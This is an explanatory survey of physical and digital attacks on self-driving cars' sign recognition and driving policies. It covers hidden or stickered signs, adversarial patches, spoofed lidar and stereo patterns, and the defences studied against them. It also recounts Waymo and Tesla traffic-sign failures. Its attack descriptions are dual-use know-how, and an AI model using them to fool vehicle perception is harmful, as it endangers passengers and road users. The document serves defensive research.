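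Official figures on missing signs are scarce, and there seems to be no national count for the United States. A Hillsborough County engineer estimated in 1997 that vandals, thieves or vehicles eventually damage, knock down or remove 25% of all the road signs put up in the Tampa area. That figure covers a sign's whole life. Suppose that a sign lasts ten years, that a quarter of signs go missing once in that time, and that each repair takes a week. The share missing on any given day is then

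0.25 × 7 ÷ 3,650,

or about one sign in 2,000. The true share could be well above or below this, because the engineer's figure includes signs that were damaged but still readable, and the repair time is a guess.

Most people who take signs do not want to cause a crash. A defence lawyer in the Florida case said that half of the potential jurors raised a hand when asked whether they had ever taken a sign, and that three of those people served on the six-person jury.

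### Failures with no attacker

Self-driving cars also disobey signs and signals that nobody has tampered with. The longest record concerns Waymo and American school buses, which flash red lights and swing out a stop sign on an arm while children get on or off. In October 2025, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, opened an investigation after a Waymo drove past a bus with its arm out. NHTSA (2025) thought similar incidents had probably happened before, because the fleet was driving about two million miles a week. Topka, director of NHTSA's defects office, later asked Waymo about a letter that listed 19 documented violations in Austin, Texas.

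Waymo recalled 3,067 vehicles that December. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo reported that the cars had stopped or begun to stop for the bus, then set off too early. After a software release changed how the system predicted other road users' behaviour, it sometimes calculated that it was blocking the bus or another priority vehicle and drove on to get out of the way. Waymo knew of 12 citations and no collisions. A better sign detector would not have prevented these violations, because the cars had at first responded correctly to the bus.

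Waymo cars continued to pass stopped school buses after a recall meant to fix the problem. On 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo in Austin stopped for a school bus and sent a human assistant in Michigan a query about whether it was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by the US accident investigation board, counts five other vehicles that passed the same bus. In November 2026, NHTSA opened a review of whether the recall had fixed the defect. According to Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026), most of the incidents happened after Waymo had finished updating the cars.

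Waymo recalled nearly 4,000 robotaxis in June 2026 after several drove past ramp closures into construction sites, according to *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones* (Miller, 2026). It issued another recall in November over closed freeway lanes and junctions where police direct traffic. By then, California had banned Waymo's cars from freeways, according to *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* (Hogan).

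One closure failure somewhat resembled an accidental sign attack. On 20 September 2026, a driverless Waymo entered a Denver street market while vendors were setting up. Nobody was hurt. The Machine Record's *A driverless Waymo vehicle drove through the South Pearl Street Farmers Market* gives two accounts. The organisers said that the car drove around the barricades. A local television station reported that someone had moved the barricades aside for vendors, and that the car followed a vendor's vehicle past a "Road Closed" sign. If the second account is right, moving part of the closure for an innocent reason was enough to let a robotaxi through, even with the sign still standing. The attacker in the earlier closed-road example had to hide two signs to get a car this far.

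In October 2025, NHTSA began investigating 2.88 million Teslas with Full Self-Driving after 58 reports of traffic violations, according to Xinhua's *美国将调查近290万辆“完全自动驾驶”特斯拉汽车* (2026). The reports covered 14 crashes and 23 injuries, and in six of the crashes a car had entered a junction on a red light. *A Tesla ran a stop sign and killed a man* (Lambert, 2026) reports that a Model 3 ran a stop sign in Buena Vista, New Jersey, and killed an 82-year-old man. Tesla's data confirmed that driver assistance was on. A petition described in NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2026) alleges that Tesla's robotaxis exceed posted limits in active school zones. The petition is based on three videos, and NHTSA has not yet decided whether to grant it.

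These failures suggest that an attacker may not need to fool a car's sign reader. A car can detect a signal and still make the wrong decision, and a human assistant can overrule a car that was right to wait. None of these cases is evidence of an attack, and counting them as sign attacks would make the threat look much better documented than it is.

### Why the absence of cases proves little

An attack could easily pass for an ordinary failure. If a car runs a stop sign covered by a bag and someone removes the bag before police arrive, the crash will seem to have been caused by a fault in the car. The car's camera recordings might show the bag, but the company holds them. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024) describes uncertainty about causes and technical details as a recurring problem for people who compile incident records. Hill and Parkinson (2026)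 note in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* that the public can learn little about Tesla crashes from redacted federal files.

Reporting duties also leave gaps. A federal order requires companies to report certain crashes, and these reports can arrive quickly. When a Waymo struck a child near a school on 23 January 2026, the company told the regulator the same day and filed the required report five days later, according to NHTSA (2026). The order does not require companies to report a car that runs a stop sign without hitting anything. The school bus violations became known largely because the school district reported them, and the bus in the January case carried cameras that record passing vehicles. Ordinary stop signs have no such cameras. Databases that depend on news reports will miss events that no journalist hears about, and an attack that fails may leave no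 trace.

The lack of cases could mean that sign attacks are hard, and many printed patterns did fail on commercial cars. It could equally mean that few people want to cause a crash this way. People hostile to robotaxis have burned Waymos, slashed their tyres and trapped them with cones. These direct attacks draw attention to the protest, whereas removing a stop sign would endanger passengers and other drivers and might never be linked to it.

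Even if Waymo had recognised and disclosed every attack, a record with no attacks would not prove that the rate is zero. Waymo's cars have driven more than 270 million miles without a driver. When an event has not occurred in n miles, a standard rule puts the highest rate consistent with the data, at 95% confidence, at about 3 ÷ n. For 270 million miles, that is one attack per 90 million miles, or slightly more than two a year at the fleet's current pace of about 4 million miles a week. The rule assumes a constant rate, which is doubtful when a single person in Denver can account for 30 incidents in three months.

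## Defences that train the sign reader or the driving policy

Manufacturers can prepare a car for sign attacks during training, either by making the network that reads signs harder to fool or by teaching the driving policy to cope with false observations. Both approaches work best when the attacker changes only a little of what the car observes, so they work less well when someone covers a stop sign with a bag.

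### Training on attacks

Ordinary training looks for weights θ that make a network's average error on its training pictures small. Adversarial training looks for weights that keep the error small even after an attacker has altered every picture as harmfully as the rules allow:

minimise over θ: the average over all pictures of [the maximum over permitted δ of J(f(x + δ), y)].

Here x is a picture, y is its correct label, f is the network with weights θ, and J is the penalty for a wrong answer. The inner maximum represents an attacker choosing the change δ that most increases the penalty, and the outer minimum represents the designer choosing weights that minimise that penalty. The training program searches for a harmful δ in a few steps, adjusts the weights so that the network reads the altered picture correctly, and moves on to the next picture. A ten-step search makes each adjustment take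 about eleven times as much computation.

In the weighted-sum classifier, suppose that one number in the image is on average 0.01 higher for stop signs than for other signs, and that the attacker may shift every number by 0.03. Ordinary training gives this number a small positive weight, and thousands of such weights together make the classifier accurate. But the attacker can reverse all of these small differences. Adversarial training therefore pushes their weights towards zero, so that the classifier relies on differences too large to reverse. This makes the classifier harder to fool, but it also removes evidence that helped it read unaltered signs.

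*Distilling Vision-Language Models for Robust Traffic Sign Perception in Autonomous Vehicles* (MohajerAnsari, Salarpour and Pesé, 2026) calls adversarial training the most widely adopted defence and lists this loss of accuracy among its main drawbacks. Another drawback is that the network is trained only on the changes that the search finds. The network may still fail if the search misses the most harmful change, or if a real attacker uses a kind of change that the designer did not permit in training.

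### A guarantee against patches

A certified defence comes with a proof that no patch up to a stated size can change its output on certain images. *PatchDEMUX* (2025) explains that the proof covers every attack within the stated limits, including those nobody has invented yet.

*PatchCleanser* (Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal, 2021) gave such a proof for a method that works with any image classifier. The defender does not know where the patch is, so the method makes many copies of the image and blanks out a different square in each. These squares, called masks, overlap enough for at least one to hide the whole patch. If the patch is p pixels wide and neighbouring masks start s pixels apart, each mask must be p + s − 1 pixels wide, so a 5-pixel patch with masks starting 5 pixels apart needs 9-pixel masks.

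The classifier reads every masked copy. If all the answers agree, the method returns that answer. If they don't, it tries a second mask in every possible position on each copy whose answer differs from the majority answer. If a copy's answer stays the same under every second mask, the method returns that answer. If no copy passes this test, the method returns the majority answer.

The proof's main condition is that the classifier reads the unaltered image correctly under every pair of masks. Suppose it does, and an attacker then adds a patch.

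- At least one first mask hides the patch, and that copy gives the right answer. The copies therefore cannot all agree on a wrong one.
- A wrong dissenting answer fails the second test, because one of the second masks hides the patch and brings back the right answer.
- If the right answer is in the minority, it passes the second test. Its first mask already hides the patch, and the classifier reads the rest correctly under any second mask.

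The method thus returns the right answer wherever the patch is and whatever it looks like.

On ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, Xiang and colleagues certified 62.1% of test images against a square patch covering 2% of the image. Accuracy on unaltered images was 83.9%, compared with 84.8% for the same network without the defence. With 36 masks, the method took 672 milliseconds per image, long enough for a car at 30 mph to travel nine metres. A version with fewer masks took 79 milliseconds but certified only 44.3%. To save time, the researchers suggest checking only some of the images in a video, or running the masked copies in parallel.

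The guarantee also depends on guessing the size and number of patches. The certified share fell to 46.1% for a patch covering 8% of the image and 20.5% for one covering a quarter. On a smaller sample, it was 63.2% for one patch covering 2% of the image but 45.8% for two patches of 1% each. The number of patches matters for road signs because Eykholt and colleagues hid a stop sign from a detector with two stickers.

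### Why signs are harder to certify

Masking part of a photograph may make a speed limit sign unreadable, even when the same mask would leave a dog recognisable. Saxena, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training*, applied PatchCleanser to photographs of 43 kinds of German road sign, with a patch covering 2.4% of the image. With normally trained networks, it certified fewer than 5% of the images. A single mask at the edge caused errors on about 3% of images in the smaller of their two networks, but a mask over the centre caused errors on 50% to 59%. PatchCleanser certified none of the 651 speed limit images, because 30, 50 and 80 look the same once a mask hides the digits.

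The researchers then trained the networks on images with two masks, placing the masks in central positions more often. The defence stayed the same, so the proof still applied.

| Network and training | Unaltered signs read correctly, with defence | Certified | Patched signs read correctly, no defence | Patched signs read correctly, with defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small network, ordinary | 93.8% | 1.7% | 76.1% | 72.8% |
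| Small network, masked images | 93.2% | 53.5% | 70.0% | 80.9% |
| ResNet-50, ordinary | 96.1% | 4.8% | 76.6% | 74.6% |
| ResNet-50, masked images | 93.7% | 60.0% | 80.7% | 85.7% |

The defence made the networks slightly worse at reading patched signs when used without the new training. After that training, the better network read 85.7% of them correctly. However, the researchers had designed those patches against the undefended network, and a patch designed to defeat the whole defence might do more damage. The network is guaranteed to read 60.0% of the signs correctly under any patch of that size. All the patches were digital. Checking one image took 666 runs of the network.

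Two other recent methods try to improve on PatchCleanser. *CertMask* (Lyu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) uses a single round of masked copies of the image, with the masks placed so that six of them hide any given patch. It reports certifying 75.5% of ImageNet images against a 2% patch. When the copies give different answers, the method returns the one that appears exactly six times, or the majority's answer if there is none. The paper's theorems concern where the masks go, and the voting rule seems open to attack. Suppose the six copies that hide the patch give the right answer. If a seventh copy also gave it and all the others gave the same wrong answer, no answer would appear exactly six times, and the method would return the wrong one. The 75.5% may therefore not be a guarantee in the same sense as PatchCleanser's.

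*MRCert* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2026) addresses a limit of PatchCleanser that matters for a car in use. PatchCleanser's certificates describe unaltered test images with known labels. Zhou and colleagues proved that once a patch fools the underlying classifier, the standard check can no longer certify the image, even if the defence recovers the right answer. The car would then have no guarantee that the answer is right. Their method can certify patched images as well, and it achieved 35.1% on this harder test with patches 16 pixels wide on ImageNet. It uses up to four masks at once, which could easily hide the whole number on a speed limit sign.

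All these methods classify a picture, but a car must first find the sign in a street scene. *DetectorGuard* (2021) offered the first provable protection for detectors against patches that hide objects. *ObjectSeeker* (2022) reported that DetectorGuard could certify only about 30% of objects in one dataset and 10% in another, even with a small patch far from the object. ObjectSeeker instead runs the detector on masked copies of the image and combines the boxes it finds. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (2025) found that ObjectSeeker's accuracy fell relatively little as the number of patches rose from one to three, but the computation it needs grows exponentially with that number. Some defences without a proof scored higher in the same comparison, but it used one standard attack rather than attacks designed to defeat each defence.

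### Learning from descriptions of signs

MohajerAnsari and colleagues' own method, LAMDA, needs no attacks in training and adds no computing time in the car. A vision-language model first writes one-sentence descriptions of each kind of sign, such as "Octagonal red sign; mandatory stop." A second model turns the descriptions and the names of the signs into lists of numbers, which stay fixed. The sign reader then trains on ordinary pictures with two extra penalties:

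total penalty = ordinary penalty + λ × description penalty + μ × name penalty.

The description penalty is small when the network's internal summary of a picture lies close to the description of the right sign and far from those of other signs. The name penalty accounts for which signs have related meanings, so confusing two speed limits counts as a smaller error than confusing a speed limit with "no entry". Setting both λ and μ to 1 worked best overall. After training, the designers remove the language parts and keep an ordinary sign reader.

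The researchers tested four networks on German and American signs. For each attack, the table shows the largest and smallest improvements, giving the share of attacked signs read correctly before and after the defence.

| Attack | Largest improvement | Smallest improvement |
|---|---|---|
| Shadows | 61.4% to 73.9% | 71.1% to 74.4% |
| Natural light | 42.3% to 55.5% | 75.6% to 76.6% |
| Printed stickers | 56.8% to 64.6% | 58.9% to 60.8% |

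The largest gains were 12.5 percentage points under shadows and 13.2 under natural light. Accuracy on unaltered signs rose in seven of the eight combinations of network and sign collection. The content of the descriptions seems to matter, because replacing them with irrelevant text made one network 6.4 points worse under shadows. Each of the nine other defences in the comparison, such as compressing or blurring the image, made at least one result worse. The comparison left out adversarial training, so it doesn't show whether this defence protects better than that one. Even after the largest improvements, the networks misread more than a quarter of the signs in shadow and over 40% of those under natural light.

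In a physical test of LAMDA, the researchers stuck two printed bars on a 35 mph sign, covering about 19% of its surface, and photographed it from four distances. Four networks read each photograph, each in an ordinary version and a LAMDA version. The ordinary versions got 6 of 16 readings right, and the LAMDA versions got 12 of 16. The improvement is encouraging, but the test used only four photographs of one sign, all taken from less than five metres away.

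More seriously, the attacker in these tests did not know about the defence. The researchers designed the attacks on two other networks and left adaptive attacks, which target the defended network, to future work. The results therefore show only that LAMDA resists patterns made for other networks. After training, the defended network is an ordinary network, so an attacker with a copy of it could calculate a new pattern in the usual way.

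Saxena and colleagues write that adaptive attacks "routinely" break defences without proven guarantees. Such defences often block only the methods that earlier attacks used. For example, if a car compresses its images to remove fine patterns, an attacker can include compression in the search and keep only patterns that survive it, just as Eykholt and colleagues searched for patterns that survive changes of distance and angle. A defence that scores well against old attacks may therefore give almost no protection against a new one. To attack a car on sale, though, an adaptive attacker needs the manufacturer's network or many attempts on a similar car, so a defence such as LAMDA could still stop attackers who rely on published patterns.

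### Making the driving policy steadier

The driving policy is a second place to stop an attack. Zhang and colleagues' 2020 paper on the state-adversarial MDP added a smoothness penalty to ordinary reinforcement learning. In simplified form, it is

κ × the average over states s of [the maximum over o in B(s) of D(π(s), π(o))].

Here B(s) is the set of observations that the attacker may show, D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the policy's action probabilities for the true and the false observation, and κ sets the strength of the penalty. For a policy that brakes with probability 0.9 when it observes the true state, D is about 0.23 if the worst permitted observation lowers that probability to 0.6, but about 0.01 if it lowers it only to 0.85. Training therefore favours policies whose actions hardly change when the attacker slightly alters the observation. The penalty follows from the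 researchers' bound on the loss under attack.

A driving policy that is steady against single-step changes can still fail against an attack that spans many steps. *Robust Driving Control for Autonomous Vehicles* found that a policy trained with the TD3 algorithm was the steadiest of its comparison methods under small single-step changes. Against an attacker that had learned to plan ahead, the same kind of policy completed only about 5% of its drives at the highest attack strength.

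Zhang and colleagues (2021) trained a driving policy and a learned attacker in alternation. The attacker is trained against a fixed policy, then the policy is trained against the fixed attacker, and the cycle repeats. This exposes the policy to planned sequences of false observations instead of isolated ones. Unlike a patch certificate, this training gives no guarantee against an attacker that learns a different strategy.

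### Two methods for a left turn

Two methods from one research group apply this idea to driving. Both use the left-turn task in the SUMO simulator from *Less is More*. The input is numbers instead of camera images, and each drive lasts at most 30 steps.

*Robust Driving Control*, from October 2025, changed what the attacker tries to achieve. Many earlier methods used a zero-sum game, in which whatever the driver loses the attacker gains. The driver earns

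v ÷ v_max − c

at each step, where v is its speed and c is 1 if there is a collision and 0 otherwise. A zero-sum attacker could therefore gain more by keeping the car slow for a whole drive than by causing a crash near the end. The researchers made the game general-sum, meaning that the two sides' rewards need not cancel out, and rewarded the attacker only for collisions.

They also placed two constraints on the driver. When its observations are true, the driver must avoid actions that the attacker estimates are likely to lead to a crash. When its observations are false, its action must stay close to the one it would have chosen with true observations, much as under the smoothness penalty. Each constraint has a weight that rises while the driver violates it. The attacker could alter the observations at every step, but only by up to ε for each number.

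*Sparse Threats, Focused Defense*, from January 2026, kept the general-sum game but limited the attacker to 5 of the 30 steps. The attacker learned both when to interfere and which acceleration to aim for. Because at most a sixth of the steps in a full-length drive would be attacked, the researchers stored attacked and normal steps separately and drew half of each training batch from each store. They applied the consistency constraint only to the attacked steps.

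The table gives the share of drives that ended in a collision, with the lowest rate among the comparison methods beside each result.

| Limit on each change (ε) | *Robust Driving Control*, attacks at any step | Best comparison method | *Sparse Threats*, at most 5 attacked steps | Best comparison method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.01 | 4.0% | 0.6% | not reported | not reported |
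| 0.03 | 25.5% | 42.8% | 3.7% | 31.8% |
| 0.05 | 12.8% | 31.8% | 4.4% | 50.5% |
| 0.07 | not reported | not reported | 38.7% | 61.3% |

In the 2025 study, the driving policy completed 100% of its drives without an attack, and 96.0%, 74.5% and 87.2% under attacks of increasing strength (ε). The paper's headline gain of 27.9% over the best earlier method is a relative increase, equal to 19 percentage points at ε = 0.05. Under the weakest attack, three of the comparison methods did better than this policy.

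The driver crashed less often at 0.05 than at 0.03, even though an attacker with the larger limit can do everything that one with the smaller limit can. If the driver was the same in both tests, the stronger attacker must have missed better attacks, so the measured collision rates may understate what a more skilful attacker could do.

The results for sparse attacks are better, but the driver was slower, averaging 11.0 metres per second without any attack, against 13.0 for the fastest comparison method. A slower car has more time to react, so some of the improvement may come from general caution. Comparing it with an ordinary policy at the same lower speed would show how much. Collisions rose almost ninefold when ε increased from 0.05 to 0.07, so the protection depends heavily on the size of the false changes.

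The two papers' results are not directly comparable, even for the same method. Without an attack, an earlier method called DARRL crashed in 1.5% of drives in one paper and 18.3% in the other. Differences in how researchers train the comparison methods can therefore affect results as much as some of the defences do.

### When the information is gone

Neither method trained the driving policy on signs, and covering a sign is a much larger change than either study allowed. If the policy had an input that was 1 when a stop sign was ahead and 0 otherwise, hiding the sign would change that input by 1, about 14 times the largest change allowed in either study.

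Raising the limit would not solve the problem. If the limit allowed a sign to be hidden, the consistency constraint would require the driving policy to act almost the same with and without the sign. The policy could do this by stopping at every junction or by ignoring stop signs, but neither is sensible. As the theory of hidden signs implies, training cannot make a policy respond differently to two identical histories.

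Sign readers have the same limit when someone covers the whole sign. They can learn to cope with partial cover, and training on masked images may help, although it was designed to defeat patches. If a branch hides the middle of a sign, a network trained on signs with masked centres can make better use of the outline and the rest of the symbol, but it cannot recover a number that is completely hidden.

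Training can teach a driving policy to infer that a sign may be missing. A simulator could remove some stop signs at random but keep the cross traffic and the penalty for driving through without stopping. The policy could then learn which other features usually accompany a stop sign, such as a painted stop line.

Suppose 400 of 1,000 simulated junctions have a stop sign. 90% of these junctions also have a stop line, as do 2% of the other 600. The simulator then removes 5% of the signs.

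| What the car observes | Junctions where the sign is missing | Junctions that never had one | Chance that a sign is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop line but no sign | 18 | 12 | 60% |
| Neither line nor sign | 2 | 588 | 0.3% |

In the earlier example, slowing down was worthwhile if the chance of a hidden sign exceeded 0.5%, so the driver should slow down at the junctions with a stop line and drive on at the others. Real signs go missing much less often than in that example. If one sign in 2,000 is missing, a rough estimate based on the Florida engineer's figure, the chance at a junction with a line falls to about 1.5%, which still justifies slowing down. The driver would be delayed unnecessarily at 12 of the 1,000 junctions.

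An attacker who knows about this training would choose a junction with no line. Training the driver in alternation with an attacker could prepare it better than random removal, if the attacker were limited to a few signs per drive instead of a few altered steps. The attacker would learn which signs matter most, such as the detour sign before a closed road, and the driver would learn where to be careful. But if signs disappeared on every training drive, the driver would expect attacks everywhere and slow down too often. Designers would have to mix in many normal drives, as *Sparse Threats* does.

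To teach the driving policy to stop, the simulator also has to penalise running a stop sign more heavily than did the driving competition whose agents mostly ignored stop signs.

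## Defences that check the sign against maps, memory and other sensors

A car whose camera finds no sign at a junction can still learn that one belongs there from a stored map, older photographs, another vehicle, a transmitter on the sign or a different sensor. Such a source helps only if the attacker can't alter it along with the sign. For example, a bag placed over a sign also hides it from a second camera, but it doesn't change a map made last month.

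### On the map but not in the image

To check a sign against a map, the car works out its position, looks up which signs lie ahead and where each should appear in the image, and compares this with what its detector finds. If the map lists a stop sign but the detector finds none, the car can follow the map and make a full stop, follow the camera and drive on, or slow down enough to look for cross traffic.

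The table uses made-up penalties. As in the earlier caution rule, slowing down has a penalty of 1, a crash has a penalty of 10,000, and a car that misses a hidden sign crashes one time in 50. Slowing down is assumed to prevent nine in ten of those crashes. An unnecessary full stop has a penalty of 3, or 10 at a green light, where the driver behind doesn't expect it.

| What the car does | Sign hidden | Sign lawfully removed | Map out of date: junction now has traffic lights |
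|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the map and stops | 0 | 3 | 10 |
| Follows the camera and drives on | 200 | 0 | 0 |
| Slows down and looks | 21 | 1 | 1 |

If nine in ten of the harmless disagreements come from removed signs and the rest from rebuilt junctions, driving on is the best choice only when the chance of a hidden sign is below about 0.6%. Slowing down is best between 0.6% and about 11%, and stopping is best above that.

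Most disagreements with the map would probably have nothing to do with an attacker. In *Multi-Modal Traffic Sign Detection with Semantic Attributes for Autonomous Driving*, Lazar, Sridhar and colleagues (2026) report that a system developed at the chip company Qualcomm missed 0.49% of signs in 221,068 recorded sequences. At that rate, a car would miss 49 of 10,000 mapped stop signs that are still standing. The rough estimate from Florida adds 5 that have gone missing. If authorities lawfully remove one stop sign in 200 each year and the map is updated a month later, it would also list about 4 that no longer apply. The car and the map would then disagree at 58 junctions, and the car should stop at 54 of them, or 93%. A two-year-old map would list about 100 lawfully removed signs, which lowers the share to 54 of 154, or 35%, but stopping would still do the least expected harm.

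The Qualcomm figure covers all kinds of sign, and stop signs may be easier to find. But even if their miss rate were ten times lower, the share would be about 70% with the fresh map. With a reasonably fresh map, deciding how cautious a car should be therefore doesn't require knowing how common attacks are, which is what made the decision hard without a map.

The check fails when the map and the camera are wrong in the same way. If someone covers a stop sign that went up after the last map update, neither source shows a sign, so the check finds no mismatch. The same problem arises with temporary signs, such as the detour sign in the closed-road example.

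Maps also do little against planted stop signs. A stop sign that the camera detects but the map doesn't list may be fake, or workers may have put it up that morning. With the figures above, a full stop is the best choice if the chance that the sign is genuine is above about 9%, and slowing down is best between about 0.6% and 9%. The car should ignore the sign only below about 0.6%, when it is almost certainly fake. For speed limits, a partial remedy is to follow the lower of the map's and the camera's values. This would have defeated McAfee's altered 35 mph sign, but a false limit of 5 km/h would still slow the car.

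Some newer systems build a map from their own cameras as they drive. *Asymmetry Vulnerability and Physical Attacks on Online Map Construction for Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes roadside attacks that used light or a printed board to make such a system on a test vehicle wrongly map a road as straight or place a turn too early. Because this kind of map comes from the same images the sign reader uses, agreement between the two is weak evidence that the sign was read correctly.

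### Old photographs as votes

In *Time Traveling to Defend Against Adversarial Example Attacks in Image Classification*, Etim and Szefer (2024) used street photographs instead of a map. Their method retrieves three older Google Street View images of the sign at the car's location, classifies them together with the current image, and takes the majority answer.

Researchers tested the voting defence on five American signs, adding an artificial shadow to the current picture of each. Without the defence, the classifier misread all five, with confidence between 78% and 94%. A version of the classifier trained on shadowed signs read two of the five correctly. The voting defence read all five correctly.

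That perfect score follows almost directly from the design. The classifier read all 15 old photographs correctly, so three of the four votes were always correct and the current image could not change the result. Like a map, the stored photographs can go out of date. If a town lowers a speed limit from 35 to 25, three old photographs outvote the new sign. Etim and Szefer suggest issuing a warning when the old and new images disagree, but note that the cause may be a genuine change. They also assume that the attacker cannot make the car retrieve photographs of the wrong junction by falsifying its position.

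The experiment tested only altered signs. A car could also use old photographs to detect a hidden sign, but it would have to look them up at every junction, because a covered sign would not trigger a search.

### Reports from other cars

A car that saw a stop sign at nine o'clock can report it to a car that arrives at ten, which helps with signs too new for the map. But if the system always uses the latest report, the first car to miss a covered sign deletes it for all the others. A map that updates itself from fleet data could also delete the sign, though more slowly, if an attacker left the cover in place. A safer rule is to keep the sign in force until the road authority confirms its removal, even if this causes some needless stops.

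A car can also send false data to other cars. *GCP* (2025) studies cars that share their sensor data so that each can detect objects outside its own view. It describes an attack that sends false data about the areas the receiving car can't see. Its defence compares the shared data with the receiver's own detections and with normal patterns of movement. Neither comparison is well suited to a covered sign, because the receiver has no detection of its own to compare and a sign doesn't move.

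### Signs with a transmitter or a code

A road authority could fit signs with short-range transmitters or print machine-readable codes on them. Radio passes through a cloth bag, so a car could still receive the signal from a covered stop sign, but the bag would hide a printed code.

To prevent forgery, the authority can attach a digital signature to the sign's message, a number that only the holder of a secret key can compute but any car can check. The message has to include the sign's coordinates as well as its meaning. Otherwise someone could move a genuine transmitter from a side street to a motorway, and passing cars would accept its message.

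Signatures don't help if the attacker removes or jams the transmitter, because the car then receives nothing. The car could detect the missing signal if it had a list of all the signs that should be transmitting, but such a list is itself a map of the signs.

### Does the object move like its label?

Other checks need no outside information and look for contradictions in what the car detects. *That Person Moves Like A Car*, by Man, Muller and colleagues, presents one called PercepGuard. A tracker supplies a series of boxes for each object, and a small network infers the kind of object using only the position, height and width of each box. If the inferred kind differs from the detector's label, the system raises an alarm.

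PercepGuard detected up to 99% of attacks by people who didn't know about it, with false alarms on at most 5% of normal objects. Adaptive attackers, who also shaped the bounding boxes to suit the false label, reduced the detection rate to 85.6%. Adding the car's own speed and the object's relative speed raised it back to 99% in simulation, because a "person" who keeps pace with a fast car is implausible. In tests on real roads and in a car park, PercepGuard caught 43 of 45 attacks that used a screen or projector to put false images on a moving vehicle. Both misses involved pictures of people moving at 2 mph, a plausible walking speed.

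Outside tests of PercepGuard were less favourable. *Fight Fire with Fire* (2023) measured an F1 score of 0.781 on 147 sequences in which cars were misread as pedestrians; a score of 1 would mean no missed attacks and no false alarms. *A First Physical-World Trajectory Prediction Attack via LiDAR-induced Deceptions in Autonomous Driving* (2024) describes an attack that shifts the boxes slightly but leaves the labels unchanged, and PercepGuard flagged it in 4 of 400 scenes. PercepGuard is not mainly meant to catch this kind of attack, but the result shows how an attacker can avoid the feature that a check examines. Muller, Man and colleagues, some of whom also worked on PercepGuard, reported in *VOGUES* (2024) that adaptive attacks on their later defence needed changes 30 times stronger than those in earlier work on misleading trackers.

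The 5% false-alarm rate limits how a car can respond to an alarm. If one object in 100,000 is under attack, only about one alarm in 5,000 is genuine. A car that stopped at every alarm would stop for one harmless object in 20. Man and colleagues recommend passing the alarm to the planner as a warning, not as a command to ignore the object.

The method detects only a narrow set of attacks on road signs. It caught every picture of a stop sign on the moving vehicle that the detector labelled a stop sign, because real stop signs don't move along the road. It might also catch the false sign formed by walking pedestrians in *Dynamic Deception*. But a man standing still in a stop-sign T-shirt moves through the image much as a signpost does, and so does a stop sign with stickers that make the detector label it a speed limit. For altered signs, Man and colleagues point to work by Gurel and colleagues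 that checks whether colour, text and shape fit the label, which would flag an octagon labelled as a speed limit. Man and colleagues state that their own method does not apply to hidden signs, which produce no boxes.

### Contradictions over time and between cameras

A sticker that works at 20 metres may fail at 30, so the vehicle may classify the sign differently as it approaches. *Enhancing LLM-based Autonomous Driving Agents to Mitigate Perception Attacks* (2024) uses a language model to look for such changes. In one case, the model detected that a stop sign had turned into a speed limit sign from one moment to the next and treated the change as an attack. A sign altered well enough to be misread from the start would show no such change.

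Ordinary conditions also make detections unstable. *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (2026) reports that an altered stop sign made perception less consistent over time, and that sun glare or fog made conditions worse. Even a small change in the sun's height had a large effect. An unstable reading is therefore weak evidence of tampering, though it is a good reason to slow down whatever the cause.

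*AD²* (2026) applies such checks to end-to-end systems, which may have no sign labels to compare. Its detector learns how images from overlapping cameras normally fit together and change over time. This makes it suited to detecting attacks that alter one camera's data. It may miss a bag over a sign, because the bag looks the same from every camera and stays the same from one moment to the next.

### Lidar, stereo cameras and pulsed light

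Lidar can supply information that a second camera can't, because road signs have a coating that reflects light back towards its source, making them stand out strongly in lidar data. Lazar and colleagues' system uses these reflections to help the camera find signs as far as 200 metres away, where a sign may be only 10 by 10 pixels. The system also rates how much of a sign is covered and whether it is readable.

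A designed pattern that hides a stop sign from a camera may leave the lidar reflection from the sign's coating intact. The car would then detect a sign without identifying it, which is enough reason to slow down. A cloth bag over the sign would block the reflection but leave a detectable object on the post, while removing the sign would eliminate both. Lidar can also help expose a picture of a sign on a poster or T-shirt, because such pictures normally lack the coating.

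Lazar and colleagues tested ordinary driving, so their low miss rate doesn't measure resistance to attack. They also found that in an earlier design, the camera and lidar placed the same sign in different positions when they were misaligned by less than a degree or out of sync by milliseconds. A defence that compared the two positions strictly would flag many of these errors as attacks.

An attacker may also deceive both sensors so that their readings agree. Gupta and Passerone describe an attack by Hallyburton and colleagues that adds false lidar points consistent with what the camera detects. Hallyburton's team tested it on three lidar-only models and five that combined lidar with cameras. The attack is designed to pass checks that compare the sensors, but it requires much more skill and equipment than covering a sign.

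Two cameras can fail together without any such coordination. A stereo system estimates distance from how far an object shifts between the left and right images:

distance = focal length × spacing between the cameras ÷ shift.

If two cameras with a focal length of 1,000 pixels are 0.3 metres apart, an object 15 metres away shifts by 20 pixels between their images. If the object has stripes that repeat every 10 pixels, the software may match a stripe in one image with the neighbouring stripe in the other. It then measures a shift of 30 pixels and places the object at 10 metres, or measures 10 pixels and places it at 30 metres.

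A team led by Sara Rampazzi found in 2026 that repeated patterns can cause errors in stereo depth across several sensors, conventional algorithms and AI models, according to the University of Florida's *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds*. A checkerboard-like pattern projected onto the back of a vehicle made part of it seem closer, which could trigger a response such as braking. Fences and other regular objects can cause the same error without an attacker. The team changed the conventional software to recognise repeated patterns and avoid the wrong match, and also modified the AI models. The work covered obstacles, not signs, but a car that uses stereo depth to check a sign's position could make the same error.

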